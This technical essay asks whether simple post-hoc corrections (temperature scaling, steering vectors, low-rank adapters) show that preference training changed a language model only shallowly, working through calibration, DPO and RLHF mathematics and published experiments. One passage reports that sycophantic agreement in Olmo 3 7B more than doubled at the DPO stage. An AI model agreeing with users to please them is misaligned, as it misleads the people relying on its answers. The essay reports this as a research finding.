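# Using simple post-hoc corrections to diagnose what fine-tuning changed in a language model

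## Preference training and the simple corrections used to study it

In preference training, a late stage in making a chatbot, developers collect judgements about which of two responses is better and adjust a language model to produce more of the better kind. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that after this stage the probabilities a model gave its answers matched very poorly with how often they were right. Dividing the model's output scores by a single number, the same on three different evaluations, corrected most of the mismatch.

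Some researchers infer from results like this that preference training cannot have changed the model much, since one number undoes most of the damage. They conclude that it must have altered how the model chooses among outputs, or its writing style, and left its knowledge and abilities as they were. That fits the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which says that a model learns nearly everything before alignment and that alignment only picks a format for using it. Others, including Lambert (2025) in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, think this badly underrates what happens after pretraining. A good deal of the disagreement is about what counts as changing a model "much".

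### From base model to aligned model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers in its weight matrices) to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in a very large body of text. The open model family Olmo 3 is a convenient example because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes it in unusual detail. Its developers pretrained the 7-billion-parameter version on 5.93 trillion tokens, then trained it on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on 50 billion more so that it could handle longer texts.

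Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Lambert compares how the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and Tülu 3 405B, an aligned model, respond to the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both correctly name George W. Bush. The base model then continues into loosely related web-style text, including mentions of the governor of Florida and a plant-breeding treaty, while Tülu 3 adds Bush's dates in office and stops.

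Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) produces the first part of that difference. It keeps the next-token objective of pretraining but trains on prompts followed by good responses.

Preference training normally comes next, and its older form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote demonstrations for SFT for about 13,000 prompts, then ranked model outputs for 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model responded to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the responses, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

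The usual reward model gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, and puts the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at $\sigma(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. Reinforcement learning then maximises the average score minus a penalty, $\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, for drifting away from the model that SFT produced. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

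$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere, and it grows as $P$ puts more weight on outcomes that $Q$ makes unlikely. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The penalised problem has a known solution:

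$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solve this for $r$, put the result into the rule for paired comparisons, and $Z(x)$ cancels, because it is the same for both responses to a prompt. That leaves a loss which developers can minimise directly on pairs of responses. This is DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\,[\,\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)\,]\bigr)$$

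Here $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of such triples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, normally the SFT model. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly training penalizes moving away from that copy. The ratio $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the factor by which training has so far changed the probability of a response. At the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, with $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls to about 0.63.

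The formula for the solution describes the aligned model as the reference model with its responses reweighted. Any model that gives nonzero probability to the same responses as the reference model can be described this way, by setting $r$ to $\beta$ times the log of the ratio of its probabilities to the reference model's. The formula therefore doesn't show that preference training changes the model only slightly. The reweighting might simply favour shorter responses, or it might favour correct proofs over subtly wrong ones.

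*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The program gives a fixed reward if the answer is right and nothing otherwise. RLVR resembles preference training, and researchers often study both with the same tools, but it is not preference training because no one compares two responses.

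The distinction matters because the aligned model that people download has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), preference training and reinforcement learning. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports about 2.3 million reasoning traces for SFT, 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for RLVR. The word "preference" is also loose here, because many of the Olmo 3 pairs match a large model's response with a small model's and automatically treat the large model's as better.

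Comparing the base model with the final model therefore combines the effects of three kinds of training. Checkpoints from each stage help separate them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) followed Olmo 3 7B through its stages and found that the rate of sycophantic agreement, roughly going along with the user for the sake of it, more than doubled at the DPO stage and persisted through RLVR. *Represented but misread* (2026) takes the same stage-by-stage approach to several open models. The order of the stages can vary, and the developers of one of these models, Apertus 1.5, put reinforcement learning before DPO.

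### What the corrections are

A post-hoc correction is a small change made after training, with the rest of the model frozen. It can act on the prompt, the weights, the activations or the output probabilities.

Start at the output. As a model processes text, each layer produces a vector for every token, the hidden state. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the hidden state into one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and a temperature $T$ divides every logit first:

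$$p_k=\frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(z_j/T)}$$

With $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At $T=2.5$, the value Kadavath and colleagues used, the same logits give 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. This distribution is flatter, and the KL divergence between the two is about 0.09. Every positive $T$ keeps the answers in the same order, so temperature can change a model's confidence in its top answer but not which answer is top.

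Before temperature scaling was used on chatbots, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) applied it to image and document classifiers in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. On one 110-layer image network, it cut the calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. They concluded that miscalibration in such networks is "intrinsically low dimensional". Those classifiers had no preference training, which is a reason to be cautious about treating a successful temperature correction as a sign of it.

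A steering vector is a vector $v$ that researchers add to the hidden state $h$ at some layer, usually with a strength $\alpha$, so that the next layer receives $h+\alpha v$. They use the same $v$ for every prompt.

A low-rank adapter changes the weights. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the technique, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains an addition to it, so that the model uses

$$W'=W+BA$$

where $B$ has as many rows as $W$, $A$ has as many columns, and the two share a small inner dimension $r$, the rank. If $W$ has $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, the adapter costs $r(n_{\text{in}}+n_{\text{out}})$ numbers instead of $n_{\text{in}}n_{\text{out}}$. Unlike a fixed vector, it makes a change that depends on the input: a rank-1 adapter always pushes the matrix's output along one direction, but how hard it pushes varies with what comes in.

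Olmo 3 7B has 32 layers and a hidden width of 4,096. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists 7.30 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 100,352 tokens for OLMo 2 7B, which has the same depth and width.

| What someone changes | Numbers to set | Share of 7.30 billion |
|---|---:|---:|
| One temperature | 1 | 1 in 7.3 billion |
| Steering vector at one layer | 4,096 | 1 in 1.8 million |
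| Rank-1 adapter on one square matrix | 8,192 | 1 in 890,000 |
| Steering vector at every layer | 131,072 | 1 in 56,000 |
| Rank-8 adapter on four square matrices in every layer | 8,388,608 | 1 in 870 |
| One whole 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 16,777,216 | 1 in 435 |
| The output matrix | 411,041,792 | 1 in 18 |
| The whole model | about 7.3 billion | all of it |

People tend to call all of these except the last "small", but they span more than eight orders of magnitude. A new output matrix is small only compared with the whole model. A prompt doesn't belong in the table because it changes no parameters and only adds text to the input.

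### Measuring calibration, and the two tests

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy: of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

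$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, ten answers could be sorted into two bins, one for confidence up to 0.5 and one for anything above. Four answers have confidence 0.4 and two of them are right, so accuracy is 0.5 and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. The other six have confidence 0.9 and four of them are right, so accuracy is 0.67 and the gap is 0.23. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.23, or 0.18.

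In this example, the model is underconfident in the low bin and overconfident in the high one. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence in both, which improves calibration for the six answers in the high bin and worsens it for the four in the low bin. A single temperature can correct a calibration curve only if the errors are mostly in the same direction.

ECE figures from different papers are also hard to compare because binning methods vary. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Kadavath and colleagues used 10 bins with equal numbers of predictions. Both counted only the model's top answer, a version some researchers call conf-ECE.

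A correction can be tested in two ways. A restoration test applies it to the aligned model and checks whether the model behaves like the base model again. A reproduction test applies it to the base model and checks whether the model now behaves like the aligned one. Both tests need a measure of similarity, such as the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, a benchmark score, or the rate of a particular behaviour, and a correction can pass on one measure and fail on another. The 2022 temperature result is a restoration test only in a weak sense, because it showed that the corrected model's confidence again matched its accuracy on those evaluations, not that its probabilities matched the base model's.

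### Five meanings of "shallow"

Suppose a correction passes. People then say that the training was shallow, and they can mean at least five things by it.

People who call a change shallow may mean that someone can make or undo it by setting a few parameters. A steering vector at one layer of Olmo 3 7B has only 4,096. But the vector is added at every token, and one that switched the model's answers from English to French would alter nearly every word, so the change would be shallow in parameters but not in output tokens.

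The number of bits needed to describe a change is different from the number of parameters it alters. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) counts bits as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program has access to the model. No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so every measured length is an upper bound. A few thousand parameters at 16 bits each take few bits to store, but a short program can also change every parameter in a model. For example, ordinary fine-tuning can change all 3 billion parameters of SmolLM3, the smallest model in the paper, and a program can reproduce that change by storing the training data and running the training again. The largest fine-tuning dataset in the paper was 30 million bits, which is a hundredth of a bit per parameter.

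A change is confined to few output tokens when the two models would write nearly the same text except at a handful of positions, such as the opening words of a reply. Such a change can still take a lot of information to describe. If a company trains a model to answer each of a million customer numbers with a fixed digit drawn at random, only one token per reply changes, but a model that gets them all right has to store about 3.3 million bits because random digits can't be compressed.

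Most steering experiments look for a change in few activation directions, meaning that the hidden states of the two models differ along one or a few fixed vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space. Such a change may still depend on many parameters. For example, a model might refuse a request whenever its hidden state moves far enough along one direction, but need millions of weights to distinguish requests that call for refusal from those that do not. Adding the vector by hand would produce refusals but would not explain how the model distinguishes these requests.

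Last, "shallow" can mean easily reversed, so that a little further training or a small edit restores the old behaviour. An easily reversed change can still alter many parameters. For example, doubling every entry in the output matrix changes 411 million parameters and doubles every logit, but a temperature of 2 undoes the effect exactly. A change that is short to describe can also be hard to reverse. One line of code can set a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix to zero, but restoring it requires the 16.8 million original values.

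## What a successful correction can and cannot prove

Someone who finds that one temperature repairs an aligned model's confidence, and concludes that preference training hardly changed the model, is relying on three premises:

1. A correction C makes the aligned model match the base model on some measure M.
2. If C does that, then training changed only what C changes.
3. What C changes is small.

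If all three are true, the conclusion follows, so any dispute has to be about the premises.

An experiment can establish premise 1, but only for a particular M. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) compared a base model, sampled with a more careful procedure, to the same model after RLVR. The two were nearly equally accurate with one attempt per mathematics problem, so measuring only single attempts would have shown a match. With several attempts per problem, the base model did much better, because reinforcement learning had made the trained model's attempts too alike.

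Whether Premise 3 is true depends on which of the five meanings of "shallow" someone uses. Temperature is a single number, but setting it to 2.5 can change whether an answer appears once in ten samples or once in a hundred.

The argument depends mostly on premise 2, which holds in one case. Suppose C acts only on the output probabilities and has an inverse, and the corrected model matches the base model exactly on every prompt. Then applying the inverse of C to the base model gives the aligned model. Temperature has an inverse, since multiplying the logits by T undoes dividing them by T. So if changing the aligned model's temperature restored the base model exactly, anyone could reproduce the aligned model by changing the base model's temperature.

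Corrections inside the network don't guarantee that reversing them in the base model will reproduce aligned behaviour. Suppose that adding a vector at layer 12 of the aligned model makes its outputs match the base model's. If someone subtracts the same vector at layer 12 of the base model, the result passes through the base model's later layers, which have different weights, so it may not produce aligned behaviour. For steering vectors and adapters, researchers have to test separately whether the correction restores base behaviour and whether its reverse reproduces aligned behaviour.

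### The distribution that preference training aims for

How close a temperature can come to the perfect case depends on what the reward favours. The solution of the RLHF objective shows how, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives it in a few lines. For a single prompt, training chooses the new probabilities $\pi(y)$ to maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_y\pi(y)=1$$

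Add a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to $\pi(y)$, and set the result to zero:

$$r(y)-\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\right)+\lambda=0$$

The terms that don't depend on $y$ go into a constant, which leaves $\log\pi(y)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+r(y)/\beta+\text{const}$, or

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, confirm that $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective by rewriting it as $-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$ plus a constant. They treat a specific case, but the same algebra works for any reward. Since a KL divergence is never negative, no $\pi$ scores higher than $\pi^*$. Physicists have long known the formula for $\pi^*$ as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity*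 (2026) remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

The formula has two limits when applied to a real model. The reference is normally the SFT model, so even a perfect reversal of preference training would recover only that model, not the base model. Training may also never reach $\pi^*$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the network can't represent the ideal distribution and $\beta$ is small, training tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring responses.

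Suppose training does arrive there. A temperature $T$ on complete responses raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. To recover $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from $\pi^*$ this way, $\pi^*$ must be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,T}$. According to the formula, that happens only if $e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{T-1}$. Taking logarithms gives

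$$r(y)=\beta\,(T-1)\,\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)+\text{const}$$

A temperature can exactly undo preference training only when the reward is a linear function of the log-probability that the original model gave the response. The constant term can differ between prompts, but the slope must be the same for one temperature to work on all of them. A reward for being correct or polite doesn't meet this condition unless it rises linearly with the log-probability. Tomihari and Sato prove that when the reward equals the original model's log-probability, training raises the original probabilities to the power $1+1/\beta$.

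### Raters who prefer familiar text

It seems odd that human judgements would follow a model's log-probabilities. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a reason from psychology: people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and a model trained on a huge body of text gives such text high probability. They call this typicality bias and write the reward as

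$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

plus a noise term that is the same for every response to a prompt and so cancels. Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is how good the response really is, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this into the formula for $\pi^*$ gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

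The last factor is constant among equally good responses, which might include many different jokes about coffee. Among these responses, preference training only raises the old probabilities to the power $\gamma$, so a temperature of $T=\gamma$ reverses it exactly.

When the responses differ in quality, the same temperature turns $\pi^*$ into a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,r_{\text{true}}(y)/(\gamma\beta)}$. This removes the sharpening but leaves the preference for better responses at $1/\gamma$ of its former strength. Someone who checked only the model's overall confidence could easily mistake this for a full restoration.

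Zhang and colleagues measured $\alpha$ on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and tested whether raters found the more probable response more helpful. $\alpha$ was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response that was one standard deviation more typical than the other had 42% to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. Across all 28,283 pairs, controlling for correctness, $\alpha$ was 0.46 to 0.49.

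In four more preference datasets, the preferred response was the more probable one about 54% to 62% of the time. GPT-4 labeled one of the four, UltraFeedback, so human psychology can't directly explain the result there.

I would expect some of the measured $\alpha$ to be real quality.

 Clear, grammatical writing is both more probable and more helpful, and equal correctness ratings don't rule that out.

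These figures also don't determine which temperature to use. Zhang and colleagues measured $\alpha$ against the average log-probability per token, while the formula needs the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of $n$ tokens, the slope against the whole-response log-probability is $\alpha/n$. With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.1$, $\gamma$ would be 6.7 for a one-token response and about 1.06 for a 100-token response. The bias looks real, but we don't yet know how much sharpening it causes.

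### A worked example

Suppose a question has three possible one-token answers, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 before preference training. The table shows two kinds of training, with the same temperature applied after each.

| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before preference training | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Sharpened: each raised to the power 2.5 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
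| Sharpened, then T = 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Reordered: third multiplied by e² | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Reordered, then T = 2.5 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

In the sharpened case, the reward is linear in the old log-probability, and $T=2.5$ restores the original probabilities exactly. In the reordered case, raters liked the third answer for reasons unrelated to its old probability, and its reward is 2 at $\beta=1$. The third answer is now the most likely, and no temperature can return it to last place because changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the answers.

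A search for the best temperature would still return a result. The KL divergence of the reordered distribution from the original is 0.29. It falls as $T$ rises and approaches 0.20 as $T$ goes to infinity, where all three answers have probability one third. This "best" correction improves the fit by about a third but discards all the information in the model's distribution about which answer is more likely.

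A quick check is to compare the model's top answers before and after preference training. If they differ on many questions, a change in temperature can't fully explain the effect of training, even if the calibration curve looks good.

### Whole responses and single tokens

The formula for $\pi^*$ applies to complete responses, but text-generation software applies temperature to one token at a time. The results are the same for a one-token answer but usually differ for longer ones. *Power-SMC* (2026) explains that this is because temperature rescales the probabilities at every token, while sharpening whole responses rescales them only once, over all possible responses.

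The problem appears even in two-token responses. Suppose that before preference training, a model starts with A 40% of the time, always followed by X. It starts with B the other 60% of the time, followed by Y or Z equally often. The complete responses AX, BY and BZ then have probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

Preference training then raises those three probabilities to the power 2.5. After rescaling, they are about 0.51, 0.25 and 0.25. The more likely first token was B, but now it is A, with probability 0.51 to B's 0.49. Applying a temperature of 2.5 to complete responses would restore the original probabilities. Applying it to each token gives A a probability of 0.503 as the first token, instead of the original 0.4. No other per-token temperature works either, because none can make B more likely than A again.

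A gained because all its probability sat in one response, while B's was spread over two. Tomihari and Sato give the size of the effect exactly. Take the odds of A against B after sharpening whole responses, and divide by the odds after sharpening each token separately. The result is

$$\exp\bigl((1-\gamma)\,[\,H_\gamma(A)-H_\gamma(B)\,]\bigr)$$

where $H_\gamma$, the Rényi entropy, measures how spread out the continuations are. It is 0 for a single certain continuation and $\log N$ for $N$ equally likely ones. In the example the ratio is $2^{1.5}$, about 2.8. If B had a hundred equally likely continuations, it would be 1,000. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title as Karan and Du's, proves that two-token models exist for which the two kinds of sharpening produce almost entirely different text.

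The difference is smaller in practice but still large. The same paper reports that Qwen2.5-7B solved 35.9% of problems in the MATH500 benchmark with ordinary sampling, 62.3% with each token sharpened to the power 4, and 71.9% with whole responses approximately sharpened to that power.

The whole-response version is impractical to compute exactly, because the rescaling would need a sum over every possible response. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly regenerating part of a response and deciding whether to keep the new version. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that such samplers miss their target distribution with realistic amounts of compute. So if a temperature works on multiple-choice questions with one-letter answers, that is weak evidence that it would work on essays.

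### One number can repair one summary figure

A correction with one adjustable number can often bring one metric to its target value, whatever caused the problem. Suppose a model answers four-option questions with 80% confidence and gets 80% of them right, so its calibration error is zero. Bad fine-tuning then destroys some of its knowledge, and it gets only 50% right while always giving its top answer a probability of 0.95 and splitting the rest evenly among the other three. Its calibration error is now 0.45. A temperature of about 3.7 lowers the 0.95 to 0.50 and the calibration error to zero, but accuracy stays at 50% because the correction doesn't restore the lost knowledge.

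*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (Xiao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a model that always assigns 25% to each of four options is perfectly calibrated but no better than guessing.

Testing the correction on new domains without refitting it would often expose the problem. If the bad fine-tuning had not affected geography, the model would still get 80% of geography questions right, but a temperature of 3.7 would make it only 50% confident, an error of 0.30. Kadavath and colleagues used the same temperature on three evaluations, so their result is much stronger evidence than three separately fitted temperatures would have been.

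The same researchers also found that a confidence measure failed on new domains. Using only trivia questions, they trained a model to predict whether it would answer correctly. Its predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions. On Lambada, where the task is to supply the last word of a passage, it gave low scores to nearly everything and was very poorly calibrated.

### A small switch can turn off a large program

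Suppose the earlier model, which stored a random digit for each of a million customer numbers, uses this table only when one component of its hidden state is positive, and that training made the component positive on every prompt. Making it negative would restore the base model's behaviour everywhere, so tests on fresh domains wouldn't reveal anything wrong. But the model would still contain the whole table, even though the correction takes only one bit to specify.

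Running the reproduction test and comparing full distributions would catch this. Making the same component positive in the base model would achieve nothing, since the base model has no table. A slightly larger correction might get the base model to reply to every customer number with some digit, which would count as a perfect match if the measure were the share of replies that consist of one digit. But the full distributions would be very different, because the aligned model puts nearly all its probability on the stored digit, while the corrected base model puts about a tenth on each digit. The KL divergence between them would be about $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats, per reply.

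### The correction may supply the behaviour

Reproduction tests can mislead because the correction itself may supply the behaviour. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained a shift adapter, which adds one learned vector per layer, the same at every position and for every input. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, it raised average accuracy from 0.620 to 0.746, while a rank-8 LoRA reached 0.745. The researchers conclude that the models already had the abilities and needed only a constant shift to use them.

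That is plausible for the 17 tasks, which test things like commonsense reasoning and subject knowledge. But Gröger and colleagues also trained the adapters on an arbitrary letter cipher and an arbitrary table of words. No model could have learned these rules in pretraining, yet the shift adapter did as well on them as LoRA. The vectors must have stored the rules, while the model supplied the ability to apply them. The shift adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B has plenty of room to store them, with about 40,000 numbers, or 640,000 bits at 16 bits each.

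Researchers can tell the two situations apart by fitting the correction on one part of a behaviour and testing it on an independent part. Gröger and colleagues propose a version of this test in which an ability counts as already present if a constant vector works on inputs outside its training data, and as memorised if the gain holds only for the training items.

The hard part is making the test inputs independent enough of the training data. The cipher substitutes the first letter of a word, so a vector that learned the substitution for "b" entirely from the training data could handle a new word starting with "b". A fair test would hold out all words starting with certain letters. Unrelated facts are better still, and some experiments with a known change use them.

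### Unrelated corrections may work equally well

A successful correction does not prove that it has found the place where training made its change, because a different correction may also work. Gröger and colleagues split what each LoRA adds into an average, which is the same for every input, and a remainder, which varies. On the 17 tasks, the average alone kept 85% of the LoRA's gain. The remainder alone kept 61%, or 84% and 75% when they removed the average in two other ways. Someone who tested only the average would conclude that the adaptation was the same for every input, but could conclude the opposite after testing only the remainder. Steering vectors raise the same problem. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) found near-equal effects from vectors that point in very different directions.

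Random corrections of equal size are the natural control, and a 2026 dispute shows how much they can change the interpretation of a result. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made thousands of copies of a model, adding different random noise to all the weights of each. They scored each copy on 200 examples of a task, kept the best 50, and combined those copies' answers to new problems by vote. Accuracy rose a great deal, and they concluded that task experts are densely packed around the original weights.

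Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains, then tested copies with unchanged weights. They added a fixed random bias to each copy's output logits and used the same selection and voting. With 1,000 copies, this raised Olmo 3 7B Instruct's score on the MATH-500 benchmark from 63.3% to 81.3%. Adding noise to all the weights gave 74.7% with 1,000 copies and 80.7% with 5,000. On an arithmetic task, adding noise to a single component of the model's first layer gave at least 85% of the full gain.

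Ordinary sampling from the unmodified model with a majority vote reached 77.7% on MATH-500, so most of the gain there came from voting over varied answers. Nearby experts may still exist, as Dufour and colleagues accept, but the accuracy figures aren't evidence for them.

A random control has to go through the same selection as the correction it checks. If a researcher tries 1,000 steering vectors and reports the best one, the fair comparison is with the best of 1,000 random vectors of the same length, not with a single one.

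Random controls are also useful for measurements made inside the model. Gröger and colleagues found that on the 17 tasks, LoRA moves different inputs in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to the shared direction. But a LoRA with random weights scored 0.84, so the high similarity is weak evidence for a constant push on its own. Their better evidence is that LoRA's shared direction had a cosine similarity of 0.64 to the separately trained shift adapter, compared with 0.06 for the random LoRA's.

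## How far one temperature undoes overconfidence after preference training

Kadavath and colleagues reported their temperature of 2.5 in a single paragraph and called the work a quick experiment. They applied this temperature to a chatbot trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" describes the poor calibration of its RLHF model as unsurprising, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. It also cites an earlier result from Bai and colleagues, whose RLHF models had gender bias scores very similar to those of a base model at a lower temperature. This reproduction test agrees with the calibration result, since one would expect both if RLHF mainly sharpens probabilities. But a bias score is one summary number, and many other changes could produce the same one.

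Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that no temperature could fix.

Their base models weren't well calibrated on every kind of question either. The largest were very well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, but replacing the last option with "none of the above" made their calibration much worse. So poor calibration in an aligned model is evidence of damage from RLHF only if the base model was well calibrated on the same kind of question.

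### Supervised fine-tuning does some of the harm

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked the calibration of the base model LLaMA-7B through both stages of alignment, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. They fine-tuned one version on Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated, and another on conversations that volunteers wrote for the OpenAssistant project. They then ran RLHF on the Alpaca version. They measured calibration on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

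Supervised fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, especially with Alpaca, and the effect usually grew as training went on. RLHF did not significantly worsen calibration further, even after three passes through the data.

This comparison unfairly favors RLHF. The supervised run that did the most damage changed all the weights, while the RLHF run used LoRA to save compute. Zhu and colleagues also found that supervised fine-tuning with LoRA barely hurts calibration, so their RLHF result may be due more to LoRA than to RLHF.

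### Four overconfident models

Xiao and colleagues tested temperature scaling more thoroughly, on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-Tulu, OLMo 2 and a version of Mistral had gone through DPO. The paper lists the fourth, Vicuna, as an RLHF model, but its developers only fine-tuned Llama 2 on about 125,000 conversations shared by users, so its overconfidence can't come from preference training.

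The researchers also chose these models because they were badly calibrated. They left out Meta's own aligned Llama 3.1 8B, which was reasonably well calibrated in their tests. So preference training doesn't always cause poor calibration, and the figures below show how severe it is when it does.

Xiao and colleagues blame what they call preference collapse. Suppose 70% of raters prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$. A model that reflected their views would give $y_w$ 70% of the probability that the two responses share. After RLHF or DPO, its share is typically larger than that:

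$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)}>P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)$$

The DPO loss can encourage overconfidence. If a pair appears once in the data with one response marked as better, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' probabilities grows, even if three in ten raters would have preferred the other response. Xiao and colleagues argue that the same tendency makes the model put most of its probability on one letter in multiple-choice questions, whether or not that letter is right. This is plausible for the three DPO models, but it can't explain Vicuna's overconfidence.

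They fitted each temperature on 3,000 questions from a medical exam, an elementary science test and MMLU, choosing the value that minimised the calibration error. They then tested it, without refitting, on 2,000 other questions from the same sources and on the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. The table gives conf-ECE and includes results for a fine-tuning method they proposed as an alternative.

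| Model | Same sources: before | One temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: before | One temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

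On questions from the same sources, one temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the error. On ARC-Challenge, it removed 74% for Vicuna but only 12% for OLMo 2. The correction transferred best to Vicuna, the only model without preference training, which is evidence against treating a successful temperature correction as a sign of preference training.

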